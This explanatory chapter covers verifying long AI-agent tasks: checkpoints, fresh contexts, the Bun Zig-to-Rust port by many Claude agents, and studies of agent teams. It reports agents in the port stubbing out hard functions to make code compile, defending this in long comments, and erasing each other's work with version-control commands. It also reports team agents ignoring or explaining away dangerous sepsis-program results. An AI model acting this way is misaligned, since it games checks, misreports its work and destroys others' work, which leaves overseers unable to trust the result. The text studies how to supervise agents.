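A test runs a program on chosen inputs, so it can miss a fault that appears only on others. A proof checker, such as Lean, uses fixed rules to verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the checker accepts a proof that a program never pays a late refund, the result holds for every possible order, but the checker cannot verify that the proof defines "late" as the shop meant it. A rule in the harness, such as the date check in the refund tool, needs no proof, but someone has to be able to state it exactly.

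Many tasks have no such check. No program can reliably decide whether a business plan is sound or whether a customer's hardship deserves an exception. Developers often ask the model to check its own work instead, with mixed results. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total on every turn. This helped Gemma 3 early on, but the checking used so many tokens that the model ran out of context sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

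### Returning to a saved state

When a check finds a mistake, the agent needs a correct state to return to. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the work, and a rollback restores it. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If it can check only the finished work and must start again after any mistake, it takes 273 steps on average. If it can check and save its work every ten steps, it takes 111. For a task of 1,000 steps, the average is 23 million steps if it checks only at the end and 1,106 if it checks and saves every ten steps.

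The developer should restore the agent's context along with its files. If she restores the shop's database but leaves the failed attempt in the prompt, the agent may condition on its own mistake and repeat it. A short note on what failed is usually safer than the full record.

Rollback works well for program code, where every version can be saved, but badly for actions in the outside world. Hägele and colleagues likewise call ensembling impractical for agents that take such actions, because the state usually cannot be reset. The developer can instead have the agent prepare refunds without paying them, so that the harness can check the whole batch, or a person can look at the unusual cases, before any money leaves the account. This delays payments and takes staff time, so she might pay small refunds immediately and hold back large ones.

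### Fresh contexts and written notes

If the parts of a job do not depend on each other, a simple remedy for drift is to start a new run for each part. A refund agent that makes more mistakes after 200 cases can handle each customer in a new run. Each run has to read the policy again, but its context does not include mistakes from earlier cases.

Sinha and colleagues tested a milder version of this on the running sum by giving Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it was given, the longer it continued correctly. This works because the last total contains everything the model needs for the next one. A wrong total would still carry over, but the model would not have a long list of errors to imitate.

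Throwing away all the history removes errors that could mislead a model, but it can also do harm, because a correct history can help. On the larger Checkers Jumping puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when each new call could make any number of moves than when each call made only one. Its later moves were also more accurate after a correct first move.

Most long jobs need some information to carry over from one context to the next, so the agent has to write notes. These notes help only if the agent uses them well. They did not help on the longer tasks set by Khanal and colleagues, and Claude never reread its own in Vending-Bench. A wrong note may be worse than none, because every later context starts from it.

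### How 64 agents rewrote Bun

In May 2026, the engineer Sumner combined most of these methods in one very long task, translating Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun is a popular tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. It had about 535,000 lines of Zig code and recurring memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler would reject automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he translated the whole program in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

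Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide, and other agents compiled a table showing how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Later agents worked from these two documents. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers had separate contexts and did not see the first agent's reasoning, so its justifications could not influence them. A fourth agent made the corrections. In one case, the new code compiled, but a reviewer noticed that it released memory while another part of the program was still using it.

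After the translation, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and fixed. The next step was to run Bun's own tests, which make more than a million checks. They were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. In the two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. By 14 May, every test passed on all six platforms.

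Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output, and he caught problems that the tests could not have prevented. Two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing a folder began to hide or erase each other's unfinished work with version-control commands, so he stopped the process and banned those commands. Later, when he asked the agents to make every part compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending these workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. Before accepting the new version, he confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped any.

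At least 19 regressions still got through. In one, the agents had put a necessary operation inside a type of check that Rust removes from the version users receive, so the program worked in development but failed for some users. In another, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The tests had not covered either case.

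The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of the original program, not including Sumner's time or the 11 rounds of security review that followed. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Anthropic has used the new version in Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code, which supports this.

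The port is strong evidence that agents can complete a task of this size, but it had unusual advantages. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and the tests could check most of it. Sumner didn't repeat the project without the guides, reviewers or supervision, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

### When nobody checks the whole

Dividing a job among many agents can create a new kind of failure. An agent told only to make its part compile can succeed by writing an empty function, which leaves the program broken. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams behaved less ethically.

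Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Even a perfect program would need to spend about $1,445 per test patient to catch that many, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. Either a single agent did the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

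With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and small for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot assume that a stronger model will make a safer team, or that a small gap on one task will carry over to another.

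The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often and so discovered fewer dangerous results. When they discovered one, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Many were keeping to their assigned part, which is usually what developers want.

Giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything did not work reliably. Neither did telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, or telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for it. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. The most reliable arrangement was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before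 dividing the work.

For each arrangement, the table shows the gain over the basic team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points averaged over five models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after adjusting statistically for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team | Gain after adjustment |
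|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that it did better mostly because it tested and fixed more. The safety lead worked in much the same way. The document did not increase testing, but probably made the programmers more cautious in their own parts, which would explain why the safety lead and the document work best together.

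This evidence is good for the sepsis task but weaker beyond it. This kind of adjustment cannot prove that the missing tests caused the gap, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had access to each run's outcome when it labelled the transcripts, which may have influenced the labels. In the news task, testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

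The reviewers in the Bun port seem to have been more useful than those in this study, perhaps because they had an original program to compare against. Sumner was also responsible for the result, and his process ran the full test suite repeatedly, so the port did not rely on an agent deciding to test the whole program.
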